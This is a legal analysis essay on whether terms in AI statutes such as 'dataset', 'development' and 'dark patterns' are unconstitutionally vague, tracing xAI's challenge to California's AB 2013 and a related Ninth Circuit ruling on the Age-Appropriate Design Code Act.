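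When a law addressed to a trade is challenged as vague, the relevant reader is someone in that trade. The government can therefore cite specialist usage to defend a word that would puzzle the general public. It needs less proof than a party who wants a court to adopt a specialist meaning, because it has to show only that the people covered can generally apply the word, not that they agree about the disputed case. A court can reject the vagueness challenge and leave the word's exact meaning to be decided later.

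### What xAI said about "dataset"

AB 2013, California's law on training data, requires developers to post a "high-level summary of the datasets" they used, covering 12 topics such as the sources of the data and the number of data points. xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, over the law on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited disclosure the next day. It asked the court to block enforcement while the case continued.

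In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI complained that the law defined neither "dataset" nor "data point". It asked whether a dataset meant each collection that a developer retrieves from a source or a broad category such as public information on the internet. It also said it couldn't tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages. Yet in the background section of the same motion, xAI defined datasets as collections of stored information used to develop and train AI systems.

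Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on 4 March 2026. In passages quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he observed that xAI used "dataset" with ease throughout its complaint. The company had offered various interpretations of the word but had not alleged that it was ambiguous "by industry standards". He also thought that the list of topics made up for any uncertainty in "high-level summary".

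The judge's point about easy use is a fair answer to the vagueness objection, but it would be a weak basis for deciding what the word covers. People can use a word fluently without agreeing on how to count the things it refers to. Suppose a developer trains on 3 billion web pages with an average of 1,000 tokens each. It could report 3 billion data points or 3 trillion. The law lets developers give general ranges, but that wouldn't close a thousandfold gap. The developer can easily solve this by stating its unit, so it doesn't have to guess at its own risk, as the Oklahoma contractors did.

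Other companies' conduct gives the judge some support. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, published by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures. The disclosures show that developers could find a workable reading. They would be evidence of a shared usage only if the companies had counted and grouped their data in similar ways. If they hadn't, xAI could cite the differences in its favour.

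Bernal left open a question that matters more for interpreting AI laws. AB 2013 refers in one place to data used "to train" a system and in another to datasets used in its "development". xAI argued that the second group is much larger. A developer might buy a collection of legal briefs, try it in a training run, and abandon both the run and the data. The developer would have used the briefs in development, but arguably not to train the released system. Bernal wrote that settling the meaning would require a fuller record, including evidence of legislative intent and of "those terms' usage in the industry". He therefore treated practitioners' usage as relevant evidence and expected the parties to prove it.

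AB 2013 partly defines "train", so industry usage can't fully settle what the word means. The definition, as xAI quotes it, covers "testing, validating, or fine tuning". Engineers normally keep test and validation data separate from training data so that they can check the model on examples it hasn't learned from, but under the statute those examples count as training data too. The definition must cover more than these three activities, since they leave out pre-training, but xAI's motion presents them as the whole definition.

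xAI's motion challenged the law both in general and as applied to xAI, but Bernal understood the company's vagueness claim to concern only the law as applied to xAI. He declined to decide whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from others, because xAI hadn't alleged that it had any. An AI company that wants a ruling on abandoned training runs under SB 53 would similarly need to show that its own total depends on them.

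xAI did win on one preliminary point. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge held that it could sue, because it had disclosed as little as it could and the state would not promise to leave it alone. He also saw a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that it would eventually win on free speech. That claim brought in the law's other audience. xAI argued that ordinary consumers lacked the expertise to learn anything from facts about datasets, and Bernal replied that this strained credulity. The state's position thus depends on "dataset" being clear enough for engineers to apply and on the resulting summary being useful to people who aren't engineers.

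xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit in March, in case No. 26-1591. Its opening brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California's answer in July defended the disclosures as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). A supporting brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compared them to an ingredient label and argued only about the First Amendment. At the hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited earlier rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December. Since the argument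 has centred on free speech, the decision may add little on what "dataset" or "development" means.

xAI also failed to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. The passages of the September ruling published in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) concern the harm the images cause and xAI's delay in suing. They don't turn on the meaning of a technical word.

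### Why the "dark patterns" rule failed

Eight days after Bernal's order, the Ninth Circuit kept a block on parts of another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, because those parts were probably too vague. One of them restricted "dark patterns", a designers' term for interfaces that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The Ninth Circuit didn't fault the technical term, so its ruling doesn't show that "dark patterns" is less clear than "dataset". The Act defined a dark pattern as an interface with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice".

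The problem lay in the rest of the sentence, which prohibited using dark patterns to encourage a child to do anything the business had reason to know was "materially detrimental" to the child's physical health, mental health or well-being. The court thought this could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. Because the provision referred to a single child, a company with millions of young users might be liable whenever one of them reacted badly, with penalties of up to $7,500 per child. The words "reason to know" didn't make the provision clearer, since a business can't know that it is causing an undefined kind of harm.

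California also defended a related provision by arguing that "the best interests of children" should have the meaning family courts give it. The judges accepted that the phrase is clear in family law, where a court studies the circumstances of one child. But a company designing a product has to decide in advance for every child who might use it, without such facts. The settled specialist meaning therefore didn't cure the vagueness, because it depended on a procedure that didn't exist in the new setting. Illinois's "generally accepted auditing standards" could prove vague for the same reason if auditors of AI models can't carry out the kinds of checks that give the phrase its meaning in finance.

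The decision suggests that SB 53's words of degree are more open to challenge than its technical nouns. "Floating-point operations" is safe, and so is the compute threshold as a whole, because most developers can tell which side of it they are on, even if a few runs are borderline. "Material" and "expert-level assistance" are less secure. SB 53 reduces the problem by tying catastrophic risk to set figures for casualties and financial damage, which are far more definite than a child's well-being.

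A vagueness challenge would be weakest against the duty to follow a published safety framework. A company that disputes a word such as "High" can hardly complain that the state gave it no fair notice of what the word meant, since the company wrote it and could have defined it. The company might still object if the Attorney General adopted a reading that no one in the field would have expected. OpenAI would struggle to make that objection about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it had acknowledged in its system card that readers might take the framework that way.
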